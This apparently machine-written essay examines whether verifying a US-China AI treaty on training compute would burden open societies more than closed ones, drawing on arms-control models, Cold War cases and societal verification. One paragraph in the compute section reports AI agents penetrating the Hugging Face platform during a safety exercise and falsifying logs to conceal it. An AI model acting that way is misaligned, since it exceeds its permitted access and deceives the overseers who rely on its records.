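# Would AI treaty verification weigh more on open societies than on closed ones?

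## What an AI treaty would have to check, and what makes a society open or closed

A treaty on advanced artificial intelligence would limit how states build the most capable AI systems. Each party would want some way to judge whether the others were complying, a process arms controllers call verification. No AI verification treaty is in force today, either between the United States and China or among any other states. A recurring worry is that the burden of verification would fall unevenly. A democracy with a free press and private technology companies might host most of the inspectors and give away most of the secrets, while an authoritarian government broke the rules in places where nobody could look. Another worry is that the sensors, records and access rights a treaty brings into a country might give an authoritarian government new ways to watch its own people.

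### Why the checking would fall on compute

Building a leading AI system takes algorithms, data, skilled people and compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply. Algorithms and data are hard to police because anyone can copy them easily, and engineers carry much of what they know in their heads. Chips are easier to track because they are physical objects, few firms can make the advanced ones, and a large training run needs tens of thousands of them wired together in buildings that use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. A treaty limiting AI development would therefore probably limit computation, because it is the ingredient that outsiders have some hope of counting.

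The usual device is a compute threshold, the amount of computation above which a treaty's duties apply to a training run. (Training is the process in which developers pass data through a model and adjust its internal numbers until it performs well.) Suppose, with an invented figure, that the threshold stands at 10^26 arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts commonly use as a yardstick, can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. Real runs reach only part of that peak, so assume 40 per cent. A cluster of 50,000 H100s then performs

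50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^19 operations a second,

and it crosses the threshold after 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. A cluster of 20,000 needs about 145 days. A cluster of 1,000 needs almost eight years, by which time the model would hardly be worth having. This is the attraction of a threshold: it catches the few organisations with very large clusters and leaves universities and small firms alone.

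Since developers use many kinds of chip, a treaty would also need a common unit. The H100-equivalent counts each chip by its performance relative to an H100, so a million chips that run at half the speed of an H100 count as 500,000. But two chips with the same peak speed can differ widely in how fast they move data in and out of memory, which often limits how fast they can train a model. A state whose chips do well on one measure and poorly on another would have a reason to dispute the formula.

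Compute is an imperfect proxy for a model's ability, which is what a treaty is supposed to limit. Algorithms improve, so the same amount of computation produces a better model each year. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halved annually (again an invented rate), then after three years a run just under the threshold would produce a model as able as one that had once needed eight times as much. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the threshold or accept that it meant less. They would also have to define a single run. A developer who trained a model in four stages, each below the threshold, would technically comply unless the treaty counted all the computation that went into the finished model, including any later fine-tuning.

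A limit on training also doesn't restrict how models are used. According to a Reuters report carried by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models penetrated the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to conceal it. A rule about training runs would affect such an episode only indirectly, by influencing which models exist. Rules about use would address the harm more directly, but they are much harder to check from outside because use leaves so little physical trace.

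### How states would check one another

Verification usually starts with a declaration, a state's formal account of the sites, chips or activities that a treaty covers. In an AI treaty, that might mean a list of data centres with the number of chips in each, and a notice for every training run above the threshold. The state may misreport what happens at a listed site, or it may leave a site off the list. Tools that expose a false entry do little to reveal a missing one.

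On-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors visit a place in the inspected state, works best against false entries. Inspectors can count racks, compare power records with the workloads the operator reported, and examine logs, but they need to know where to go. To find missing entries, the parties may agree on challenge inspections, which one side demands at short notice because it suspects a violation, including at places the other side never declared. These are much more intrusive, and a state will want some protection against a rival who demands one just to look around a sensitive facility.

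States also monitor each other without consent, using satellites and other methods known in arms control as national technical means. An analyst can identify a large data centre under construction, its cooling equipment and its power lines in satellite images, but cannot tell whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an old one for customers. The analyst may also miss a modest cluster inside an existing factory.

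A treaty could also rely on checks built into the hardware. An on-chip mechanism is a function in an AI chip that reports on, or restricts, where or how the chip is used. The simplest kind checks location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives after *t* seconds puts the chip within *ct*/2 of the server, where *c* is the speed of light. A delay of 10 milliseconds means a distance of at most 1,500 kilometres, which is enough to tell one region from another but not to identify a building. More ambitious designs would have the chip keep a signed record of its work, or stop working unless somebody renewed its licence. All of these mechanisms depend on the chip resisting tampering by owners with plenty of time. They also can't check chips that lack the function, which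 matters for a country such as China that makes some of its own chips.

Finally, societal verification relies on a country's citizens, employees, journalists and researchers, instead of official inspectors, to detect violations. How much of it a state permits depends on how open its society is.

### What makes a society open or closed

"Open" and "closed" bundle together three features that affect verification in different ways.

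The flow of information concerns who can find things out and publish them. In an open society, a local reporter can write about the substation going up beside a new data centre, and an employee who talks to her could lose his job but probably would not go to prison. The government of a closed society controls the press and punishes unauthorised disclosure. Openness of this kind helps a foreign government check for missing sites, whether or not the treaty provides for inspectors.

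Legal limits on government, however, can make inspection harder. Where courts are independent, a company may be able to refuse an inspector entry, demand a warrant or sue over the loss of a trade secret, and the government that signed the treaty has to respect the result. A government without such limits can order any site in the country opened or closed to inspectors, and nobody inside the country can force it to do otherwise.

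Who owns the economy determines whose records the declaration would draw on. If private firms own most of the compute, the state has to compel them to report and may not have the facts until they do. Those firms' customers, auditors and competitors also hold some of the same information. If the state owns or directs the major firms, it can gather the facts more easily, but outsiders have fewer independent accounts to check the official one against.

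Real states mix these features. Singapore has courts that foreign companies trust in commercial disputes and a press that operates under tight constraints. China has large private technology firms under a government that can direct them. The United States has a free press, but it also runs classified programmes that the press learns about late or never, and its government wants to steer private compute. In November 2026 President Trump said that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Openness is therefore a matter of degree, and a state can be open in one respect and fairly closed in another. In arguments over verification, it helps to ask which of the three features a claim about "democracies" or "autocracies" depends on.

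### The reference case and the two claims

To compare the arguments, suppose the United States and China agree to declare every training run above a compute threshold. The agreement does not ban large runs, so both countries can go on building AI systems. Each needs to know whether the other's declarations are accurate and complete. A covert programme is prohibited AI work that a state conducts or tolerates in secret, which here would mean an undeclared run above the threshold.

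The worked examples use two simplified states. Their figures are invented for the arithmetic and are not estimates of American or Chinese holdings.

| | State A (open) | State B (closed) |
|---|---|---|
| Declared compute | 10 million H100-equivalents | 1.9 million H100-equivalents |
| Declared sites | 200 | 50 |
| Average per site | 50,000 | 38,000 |
| Time for an average site to reach 10^26 operations | about 58 days | about 76 days |

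State A holds 84 per cent of the declared compute and 80 per cent of the declared sites. An average site in either country could cross the illustrative threshold within a season. A covert programme could complete an undeclared run in under five months with 20,000 hidden chips, equal to about 1 per cent of what State B declares.

The claim that verification weighs more on open societies has two parts, one about burden and one about detection. The first is that State A would receive more inspectors, expose more commercial secrets and fight more of the resulting lawsuits. The second is that State B could hide a violation more easily, an argument that goes back to Cold War disputes over inspecting the Soviet Union. Either could be true without the other. State A might host four times as many visits and still learn enough about State B to be confident, or the two might host equal numbers and learn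 very different amounts about each other. Counting visits may also overstate State A's burden, because a foreign inspector may learn little there that was not already public, and a great deal in State B.

The other claim is that the danger of host capture is greatest in closed societies, where no court or newspaper would hinder it. Host capture occurs when the host government, meaning the government of the territory where monitoring equipment or inspectors operate, uses treaty equipment, data or powers for its own ends. For instance, it might use them to identify which of its citizens rent computing power and what they do with it.

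The two claims point to conflicting remedies. If State B hides things easily, the natural answer is to monitor it more, with more sensors, fuller records and wider access. But State B's government could use the same equipment against its population. A treaty designer who cared only about detection would probably write a quite different treaty from one who cared only about limiting surveillance.

### Where diplomacy stands

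The United States and China have a dialogue on AI and a promised channel for emergencies, but they are not yet negotiating anything like the reference case. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, described talks held before the September summit in Washington as "candid, in-depth and constructive" in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After the summit, the White House announced a bilateral channel for serious incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with Trump's preferred term for AI, which would meet again by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that the Chinese foreign ministry's one-page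 statement also promised an incident mechanism and a November dialogue but gave few details.

Even this modest channel faces a smaller version of the declaration problem. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. A government cannot report an incident that it has not learned about from its own companies. The channel also gives neither side a way to find out about an incident that the other prefers to keep quiet.

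Expectations were low that autumn. On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same day Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that there had been technical-level conversations and "we don't have anything to announce", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

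Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI that always remains under human control. The next day Trump announced that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" but, KJZZ reported, gave no details of their content, timing or application. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent described a more specific understanding that neither side would launch a major military operation without human involvement.

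That understanding concerns how AI is used, which is difficult to verify. An outside observer has no obvious way to establish whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or just approved it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that the two had yet to decide which operations count as major. The understanding sets no limit on training and doesn't require either government to declare anything. For now it rests largely on one cabinet member's account in a television interview, which shows that even the government of an open society can publish little about what it has agreed.

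*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news group UDN, reported that both sides had confirmed the dialogue would resume on 27 November and were preparing for it through existing trade consultation channels. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired the September round. Economic officials, rather than arms control negotiators, are therefore in charge. It is unclear whether the November session took place or what it produced, so the Shenzhen statements are the firmest result so far.

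Politics in Washington leaves little room for more. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. Days earlier, his Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips over Beijing's objections. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support, though he thought dialogue could still build some confidence. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

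## Why equal inspection rights can give unequal assurance

Even if the treaty in the reference case gave the United States and China identical inspection rights, the two governments might end up with very different levels of confidence in each other. A visit is less useful to the inspecting side if it would have learned the same things anyway, and the harm to the host depends on what else the inspectors notice.

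### Enough to catch cheating, too little to help an enemy

States could save a great deal of money by agreeing to limit their weapons, but they rarely do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspections are the problem. Inspections can ease a government's fear of secret cheating, but an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

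Coe and Vaynman's model has two states, a host H that may arm in secret and a monitor M that wants to prevent it (B and A in their paper). In each period M either takes a step that consumes resources, such as war or an arms build-up of its own, or offers H a division of whatever is in dispute. H chooses whether to admit monitoring and whether to spend *k* on secret arming, which succeeds in that period with probability λ. If the attempt fails, M notices it with probability τ, which is higher if H admits inspectors. Both states value next period's gains at a fraction δ of this period's. If one period of peace is worth 1 to the two states together, lasting peace is worth 1/(1 − δ).

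H will keep a deal only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − V) − k.

The right-hand side is what H expects to gain by cheating. N is the value to H of a conflict once it has the new weapons, and V is what H gets after M catches it. S, on the left, is the surplus the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race. It is therefore the most M can offer H for good behaviour. H loses that reward if M detects a failed attempt, or if the attempt succeeds and the new weapons become visible. Better monitoring makes this loss more likely, so the inequality sets a minimum level of monitoring, τ_min.

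A second condition keeps openness from becoming too dangerous:

1 + δX(τ) + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] − k ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

X(τ) is the value to M of attacking H, or out-arming it, while H is open to monitoring, and it grows as the monitoring becomes more revealing. The next terms are H's prospects if it throws the inspectors out and arms openly, with C standing for its position if the first attempt fails. The 1 is the current period, whose gains the two have already divided. If the total exceeds the value of lasting peace, no division can satisfy both sides. That fixes a maximum, τ_max, and negotiators need a level of monitoring for which

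τ_min ≤ τ ≤ τ_max.

When τ_min lies above τ_max, no such level exists.

A deal can be possible even when H is strongly tempted to cheat. If inspectors could learn only whether H was complying, H would have no reason to object to inspections close enough to deter cheating, however strong the temptation. M may also see enough from outside to need no inspectors. After the First World War, the naval powers limited battleships without inspection because a battleship took years to build in yards that spies and reporters could watch. They failed to limit aircraft because civilian factories could switch quickly to military production, and the inspections needed to check them would have exposed too much else.

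Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in the interwar conferences, the Cold War and the dispute over Iraq, cases that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the arms races, not the share of the spending that a better inspection regime would have prevented.

### When the forbidden activity looks like ordinary business

How much inspectors need to see depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* classifies 24 military technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and a treaty needs more monitoring when it is low. Integration is how widely armed forces and civilian industry use the technology. High integration makes monitoring more damaging, because inspectors who check one use also see many others.

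| | Easy to tell military from civilian use | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range ballistic missiles: best prospects for agreement | Nuclear material: agreement possible with intrusive inspection |
| **Many uses** | Warships, aircraft: agreement possible with limited inspection or none | Cyber weapons, drones, anti-satellite weapons: the "dead zone" |

Both problems are severe in the dead zone. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, because systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. Inspections might have solved this problem, but the administration thought they would reveal too much.

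Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and expect efforts to control it to fail. Their reasoning concerns military AI systems, whose purpose lies in software that resembles civilian software. A treaty on training runs avoids part of this difficulty by covering every run above the threshold, whatever the model is for. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could similarly have banned all motor vehicles, which would have spared inspectors from having to tell military ones from civilian ones, but at great cost to the economy. Declaring training runs is a far smaller burden than such a ban.

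AI does badly on the remaining factor, integration. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines almost the same reference case and notes that a single cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking the size of a training run could also learn where the bottlenecks are, how fast the country could mobilise its chips and how a leading laboratory organises its work. Compute therefore looks closer to warships than to cyber weapons, though training is harder to tell from ordinary customer use than a destroyer is from a freighter.

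### The same inspections in two different countries

A simpler version of the first condition shows what openness does to the result. A government gains G if its cheating succeeds and loses L if the other side catches it, which happens with probability p. Cheating pays when (1 − p)G exceeds pL, so the government has a reason to comply once

p > G/(G + L).

If G = 3L, p must exceed 0.75. This figure and the ones that follow are invented.

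Suppose inspectors have a 0.5 probability of finding a covert programme in either of two states. State A is open, so there is also an independent 0.8 probability that an employee or a journalist exposes the programme. State B is closed, and nothing leaks. A programme in A goes undetected only if inspectors miss it and nobody exposes it, which has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The detection probability p is therefore 0.9 in A but 0.5 in B, so the same inspection rights comfortably deter A and leave B with a reason to cheat.

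Deterring State B requires an inspection level just above 0.75. Under equal rights, State A accepts the same level, which is half as much again as before and raises the probability of detecting cheating there, *p*, from 0.9 to 0.95. B hardly needed those five extra points of assurance. Leaks alone would expose cheating in A with probability 0.8, which is already above the level needed for deterrence, so all A gains by hosting inspectors is B's consent to host them too. If leaks expose cheating with probability *q*, each extra point of inspection adds 1 − *q* of a point to detection, which is a full point in B and a fifth of a point in A.

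These results depend heavily on the 0.8, and evidence on leaks may support a lower number. At 0.3, inspection at 0.5 would bring A only to 0.65, and both states would have a reason to cheat. The results also assume that leaks and inspections are independent. If leaks come mainly from the large commercial sites that inspectors visit anyway, A's true figure is between 0.8 and 0.9. But a leak can also tell inspectors where to go, which could raise the figure.

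Time may be the weakest point. If these are annual probabilities and detection risk accumulates evenly, a run on 20,000 hidden chips would finish in 145 days, when the probability of detection would have reached only about 0.60 in A and 0.24 in B, both below 0.75. Late discovery still deters if the punishment is severe enough, but Daley argues that a regime has failed to give a warning if it finds the run only after developers have trained and copied the model. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a high λ has this effect, because the monitor must watch more closely when the host can succeed faster.

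### What a clean year is worth

Detection also determines how much reassurance silence gives. Let each government begin with a 20 per cent suspicion that the other has a covert programme, and let a year pass without a discovery. Under Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, the suspicion becomes

0.2(1 − p) / [0.2(1 − p) + 0.8].

After a quiet year, the probability that State A is cheating, with p = 0.9, is 0.02/0.82, or about 2 per cent. For State B, with p = 0.5, it is 0.1/0.9, or about 11 per cent. B's government therefore has little reason to worry about A, while A's government still has substantial doubt about B.

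More years of inspection can narrow the gap. If each year's search is independent, suspicion of B falls to 6 per cent after two clean years and 3 per cent after three. But inspectors may miss a programme for the same reason each time. For example, the 0.5 might mean that they would certainly find a programme in half of the possible hiding places and would never look in the other half. A clean first year would then rule out the half they search, and suspicion would stay at 11 per cent however many clean years followed. A would need access to different places to reduce it further.

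The government with the weaker evidence may also have more people to convince. *The politics of verification*, a chapter in a 1985 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, contrasts the small, fairly uniform group that judged an agreement in Moscow with the two-thirds of the Senate that an American president had to win over. Daley expects opponents of an AI treaty to use any remaining uncertainty to demand deeper access, which would make the inspected side more afraid of espionage and less willing to share data.

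### What a closed state loses when inspectors arrive

So far the closed state seems to have the advantage, but its ceiling on monitoring, τ_max, is lower because each visit does it more harm. Coe and Vaynman compare a state with a free press, where civilian firms own the sites to be inspected, with one where the government controls the press and the military owns the sites. Inspectors have little left to discover in the open state, but in the closed state they may learn about other weapons, the condition of the economy, corruption and dissent in the army.

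Suppose B cannot safely accept inspection above 0.6. With equal rights at that level, the chance of detecting a violation is 0.92 in A and 0.6 in B. B therefore has ample assurance about A, but A has less than the 0.75 it needs about B. If A insists on 0.75, B refuses the treaty.

Iraq is the clearest case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and sites belonging to the Special Security Office. That office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

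A refusal is weak evidence of cheating when a government has other reasons for secrecy. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a cheating government of either kind turns inspectors away 90 per cent of the time, an honest closed one 60 per cent and an honest open one 10 per cent. If the probability of cheating was 20 per cent beforehand, a refusal raises it to 27 per cent for the closed state and 69 per cent for the open one.

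There are two reasons for caution about the claim that inspection burdens closed states more. Coe and Vaynman treat each state as a single actor, so they count a danger to Saddam as a danger to Iraq, although many Iraqis would have disagreed. Open societies also have secrets to protect. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed inspection because some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries didn't know.

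### The Soviet objection and the test ban

The Soviet Union called inspection espionage for most of the Cold War. In 1946 it wanted the powers to ban nuclear weapons first and settle supervision afterwards, arguing that monitoring without disarmament was spying. When President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that each country let the other's aircraft photograph its territory, Moscow refused. SIPRI judged that the objection had merit, because American bomber planners lacked accurate information on Soviet targets, which the flights would have supplied. But SIPRI also noted a widespread belief that Washington had expected the refusal. Both sides made offers they knew the other would reject, so their statements about inspection are an imperfect guide to how much it would have harmed them.

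American analysts also saw the imbalance. Coe and Vaynman's appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* cites a 1951 CIA estimate that the United States would gain relatively more incidental information from mutual inspection, because Soviet society was closed. But the estimate's conclusions were mixed, and the CIA expected the Soviet side to "gain heavily" on atomic research. Better evidence that Moscow meant what it said is that in 1959 it accepted on-site inspection in Antarctica, where it had no military secrets to protect, after rejecting it at home.

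The dispute over a nuclear test ban fits the theory less well. Seismometers could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, an expert conference had therefore recommended visits to the sites of doubtful events. The United States at first wanted access to any unidentified tremor, then asked for 20 inspections a year, and by early 1963 had come down to seven, with an undisclosed fallback of six. The Soviet Union had moved from none to three and would go no further. Daley describes both sides' numbers as political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and SIPRI reported that a growing number of American experts thought three would be enough to deter violations.

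The quota alone could not determine the chance of catching a secret test, which also depended on how many tremors were doubtful. In a hypothetical year with 20 doubtful tremors, one of them a secret test, three inspections chosen at random would find the test with probability 0.15, and seven would find it with probability 0.35. If better instruments cut the list to four, three inspections would find it with probability 0.75, and four would cover the whole list. The Soviet Union offered to accept unmanned seismic stations on its territory, which could have shortened the list, but the United States turned the proposal down.

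It is hard to believe that four more visits a year, on top of the three Moscow had already offered, would have exposed enough to be worth losing a treaty. A 1963 paper for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency identified the exposure of target information as Moscow's main worry. The second was the presence on Soviet soil of an authority that the leadership did not control, but the three visits would already have allowed that. Bargaining and domestic politics probably explain much of the rest of the deadlock. The two sides also still disagreed over procedures and treaty language, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

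In the 1980s the roles partly reversed. In negotiations to ban intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". As agreement came closer, American officials grew alarmed that Soviet inspectors might get near stealth technology and advanced radar, and they retreated to a narrower plan. Soviet political leaders, meanwhile, were overruling their generals. Marshal Akhromeev had objected to inspections of conventional forces because visitors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. Foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze later wrote that the resistance had been mainly an effort to hide weaknesses. Much of the harm inspection did to the Soviet side therefore fell on officials whose failures had been hidden by secrecy.

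The American retreat is the more useful precedent for AI. Leading American laboratories hold trained models and methods that rivals want to see and that a free press doesn't publish. A treaty on large training runs would send inspectors to those laboratories, and an inspection there could harm the open state more than a visit to an ordinary data centre would harm the closed one.

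## What open societies reveal without being inspected

In the two-state example, the open state had an invented 80 per cent chance of exposing its own covert programme. Whether a figure like that is realistic depends on who in a democracy would come across a violation, and whether they would recognise it and tell someone.

### The paper trail of a data centre

A hidden cluster of 20,000 H100s could cross the illustrative threshold in 145 days. Assuming for this example that each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including servers and cooling, the cluster draws 28 megawatts, about as much as 20,000 American homes. A private company that adds such a load in an open society deals with many people who have no reason to keep quiet about it. The electricity utility has to plan the connection, and neighbours may complain to the local council about the noise. If the company sells shares to the public,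 its accounts will show heavy spending. A contractor can sue over an unpaid bill, which puts details of the job in a public court file. Legislators may hold a hearing on why electricity prices have risen. A reporter or a foreign embassy can piece this information together, even though none of these people is looking for treaty violations.

Like satellite images, such records reveal much more about buildings than about what the chips inside are doing. If a developer carried out an undeclared run at a known data centre, the planning file would not change. Only the people who worked on the run, or perhaps customers who noticed that the company had less computing time to sell, would have a chance of knowing.

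A determined violator could also leave less evidence. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that outsiders can reliably find covert data centres and would rather track the chips. One reason is distributed training, in which several sites share the work on one model. They mention 5,000 chips as an example of a modest cluster that could take part. Four such clusters would supply the 20,000 chips, and each would draw 7 megawatts, which a company could more easily pass off as a factory's ordinary consumption.

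Even so, a foreign government would start out knowing a great deal about the United States. *Inspection for Disarmament* (Melman, 1958) reports on a Columbia University study of how inspectors could police a ban on missile production, which used the United States as its test case and relied only on public information. The contributors worked out that long-range missiles needed extremely accurate gyroscopes and accelerometers, and that only a limited number of factories could make the machine tools for them. The Soviet Union published nothing comparable to the US Census Bureau's industrial statistics or ordinary American trade directories, so a team working from Soviet publications would have had far less information.

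### The argument of 1987

*The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, made the claim bluntly when Washington and Moscow were close to a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It argued that America's open and adversarial politics forced the government to keep its agreements, and that Moscow could learn what it needed from the American media, public debate and congressional hearings. The United States had no comparable sources of information on the Soviet Union.

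The imbalance affected even the figures used in negotiations. Dewey complained that Moscow did not release figures for its own weapons and simply accepted or rejected Western estimates. If Moscow accepted an American estimate of 440 SS-20 missile launchers when it really had 800, a 50 per cent cut would leave 400 where the West expected 220. If it destroyed only half of the agreed 440, it would keep 580.

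People on the other side of the arms control debate partly agreed. Jerome Wiesner, who sat on the president's Science Advisory Committee, wrote the foreword to *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of the American scholarly journal *Daedalus*. He observed that technical journals, leaks to newspaper columnists and the Congressional Record gave out a great deal of military information that the government officially regarded as secret, and that nobody could stop this. In the same issue, for example, the physicist Bernard Feld repeated figures he had occasionally heard from "apparently reliable sources" on how much nuclear material the Soviet Union could hide, from enough for about 50 large thermonuclear bombs to enough for about 500. He noted that most of the existing information on the subject was classified.

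But Dewey's paper also contains a good counterexample. The two superpowers took complaints about violations to a joint body called the Standing Consultative Commission, and Congress could not see its records. As Dewey pointed out, the Soviets already had any secrets in them, so Soviet officials knew more about these complaints than American legislators did. An administration that preferred to settle a dispute over AI declarations quietly might also keep the records from Congress, and the hearings and newspaper stories that the asymmetry depends on would come late or not at all.

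### A radar in Siberia and a secret weapons programme

The best-documented Soviet violation was a radar too big to hide. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences, allowed each side to build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outward. The Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east. According to Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Moscow reportedly decided to build it in 1979, with the Politburo's approval, and construction began in 1981 or 1982. American intelligence found it in July 1983. One of its two main buildings eventually stood 270 feet tall.

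American officials had expected satellites to catch any such radar almost at once. Dewey puts the delay at about 18 months and attributes it to American analysts concentrating their limited resources on a few strategically important areas, which did not include Krasnoyarsk. The delay did little military harm because a radar of this kind takes five to seven years to build. In an AI programme, however, a search that took 18 months would find the 20,000 hidden chips more than a year after they had finished their run.

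Even after the radar was discovered, Soviet negotiators insisted for several years that it was for tracking objects in space. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, did not promise to dismantle it without conditions until September 1989. A month later Shevardnadze, his foreign minister, called it a "clear violation" and claimed that the political leadership had needed four years to learn the truth. Koch and colleagues do not believe him, because in 1987 he had co-signed guidance on the Soviet negotiating position about the radar.

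Former Soviet officials have said that Moscow knew the site would break the treaty and expected the United States to find it quickly but treat it as a technicality, so secrecy may not have been the main calculation. Moscow had some grounds for expecting leniency. In March 1987 President Reagan said that compliance with past agreements was an essential condition for new ones, but in December he signed the missile treaty with the radar still standing. A violator can follow an open society's public debate about how to respond to the violation.

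Satellites could photograph much less of the Soviet biological weapons programme than of the radar. The Soviet Union belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, but secretly kept developing them in a programme associated with Biopreparat. The convention provided for no inspections. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the convention failed to detect the violation and defectors exposed it. A covert training run in an existing building would probably resemble this programme more than the radar, in which case a foreign government would depend on somebody who knew about the run and managed to get out. But Biopreparat is weak evidence that such people usually appear, because nobody can count the programmes whose staff stayed silent. Defectors may also leave years after the work they describe.

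### Making every citizen an inspector

Arms controllers once hoped to make such disclosures routine. Melman estimated that an attacker would need 200 to 400 large missiles to devastate a big country, and that building them would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years, at about 400,000 hours of labour each. Many people would have to take part, and the defection of even one would reveal the programme. Under his proposal for "inspection by the people", a treaty would oblige citizens to report violations to an international inspectorate. Bansak (2012) traces the idea to American debates over a ban on nuclear tests.

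The physicist Joseph Rotblat revived the idea of societal verification after the Cold War. In *Societal Verification* (1993), he argued that instruments and inspectors could verify deep cuts in nuclear arsenals but could not alone guarantee that nobody had kept a few bombs. Citizens would have to fill the gap by reporting violations, and each state would make this a right and a duty under its own law. Scientists would watch for colleagues who changed jobs or stopped publishing, laboratories that hired more young engineers than their stated work required, and unexplained purchases of equipment.

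These writers considered why a person might not report a violation. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn wanted the United Nations to offer informants rewards and asylum, and to forbid governments from punishing them. Lewis Bohn, of the RAND Corporation, wanted to make it a crime to conceal a violation. The physicist Leo Szilard suggested a tax-free reward of a million dollars, paid by the accused government, which could recover the money if the information proved false. Rotblat worried that money would attract false reports. Melman proposed that inspectors constantly mail themselves letters from all over the country to check whether the authorities were intercepting the mail.

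Some polling suggested that people would co-operate with inspectors. In 1958, pollsters working for Melman's study asked people in six countries whether they would report a secret attempt to make forbidden weapons to a world inspection office. In Japan 83 per cent said yes, compared with 80 per cent in the United States, 73 per cent in West Germany, 63 per cent in both France and India, and 50 per cent in Britain. Scientists and engineers were more willing than others, by 84 per cent to 69. But people risk nothing by telling a pollster they would inform on their own government. All six countries were also democracies, and Melman conceded that inspectors in the Soviet system would probably have to manage almost without the public's help.

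An ordinary whistleblower law covers only part of what these schemes would. If an AI company hid a training run from its own government, a law against firing an engineer who reported it might be enough, since the government would want to hear from her. If the government had ordered the run, she would be disclosing a state secret to foreigners, and a rule against dismissal would not keep her out of prison. Democracies punish such people too. Rotblat's examples include Mordechai Vanunu, who received a long prison sentence for revealing Israel's nuclear weapons work, and the physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom the Soviet Union sent into internal exile. Israel has a free press and independent courts, and Vanunu's information did get out, but few employees would risk a similar sentence.

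For AI, Scher and Thiergart recommend guarantees of asylum, reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, and interviews with AI staff in neutral places. They think governments could have these ready within a year because nothing new would need to be invented. Inspectors would still have to decide whom to believe. Rotblat wanted them to disregard anonymous reports and check an informant's good faith before acting, to guard against hoaxes. That rule would exclude many of the people in closed societies who most need protection. A Chinese engineer whose report could break her country's secrecy laws has good reason to withhold her name. Even if a treaty required Beijing to permit such reports, she would not know how the police intended to behave.

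### What a thousand insiders are worth

Suppose that *n* people know about a covert programme and that each has a probability *q* of exposing it in a given year, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

With invented values for *n* and *q*, the results are as follows.

| Yearly chance that one insider leaks | 100 insiders, one year | 1,000 insiders, one year | 1,000 insiders, 145 days |
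|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 33% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 4% |

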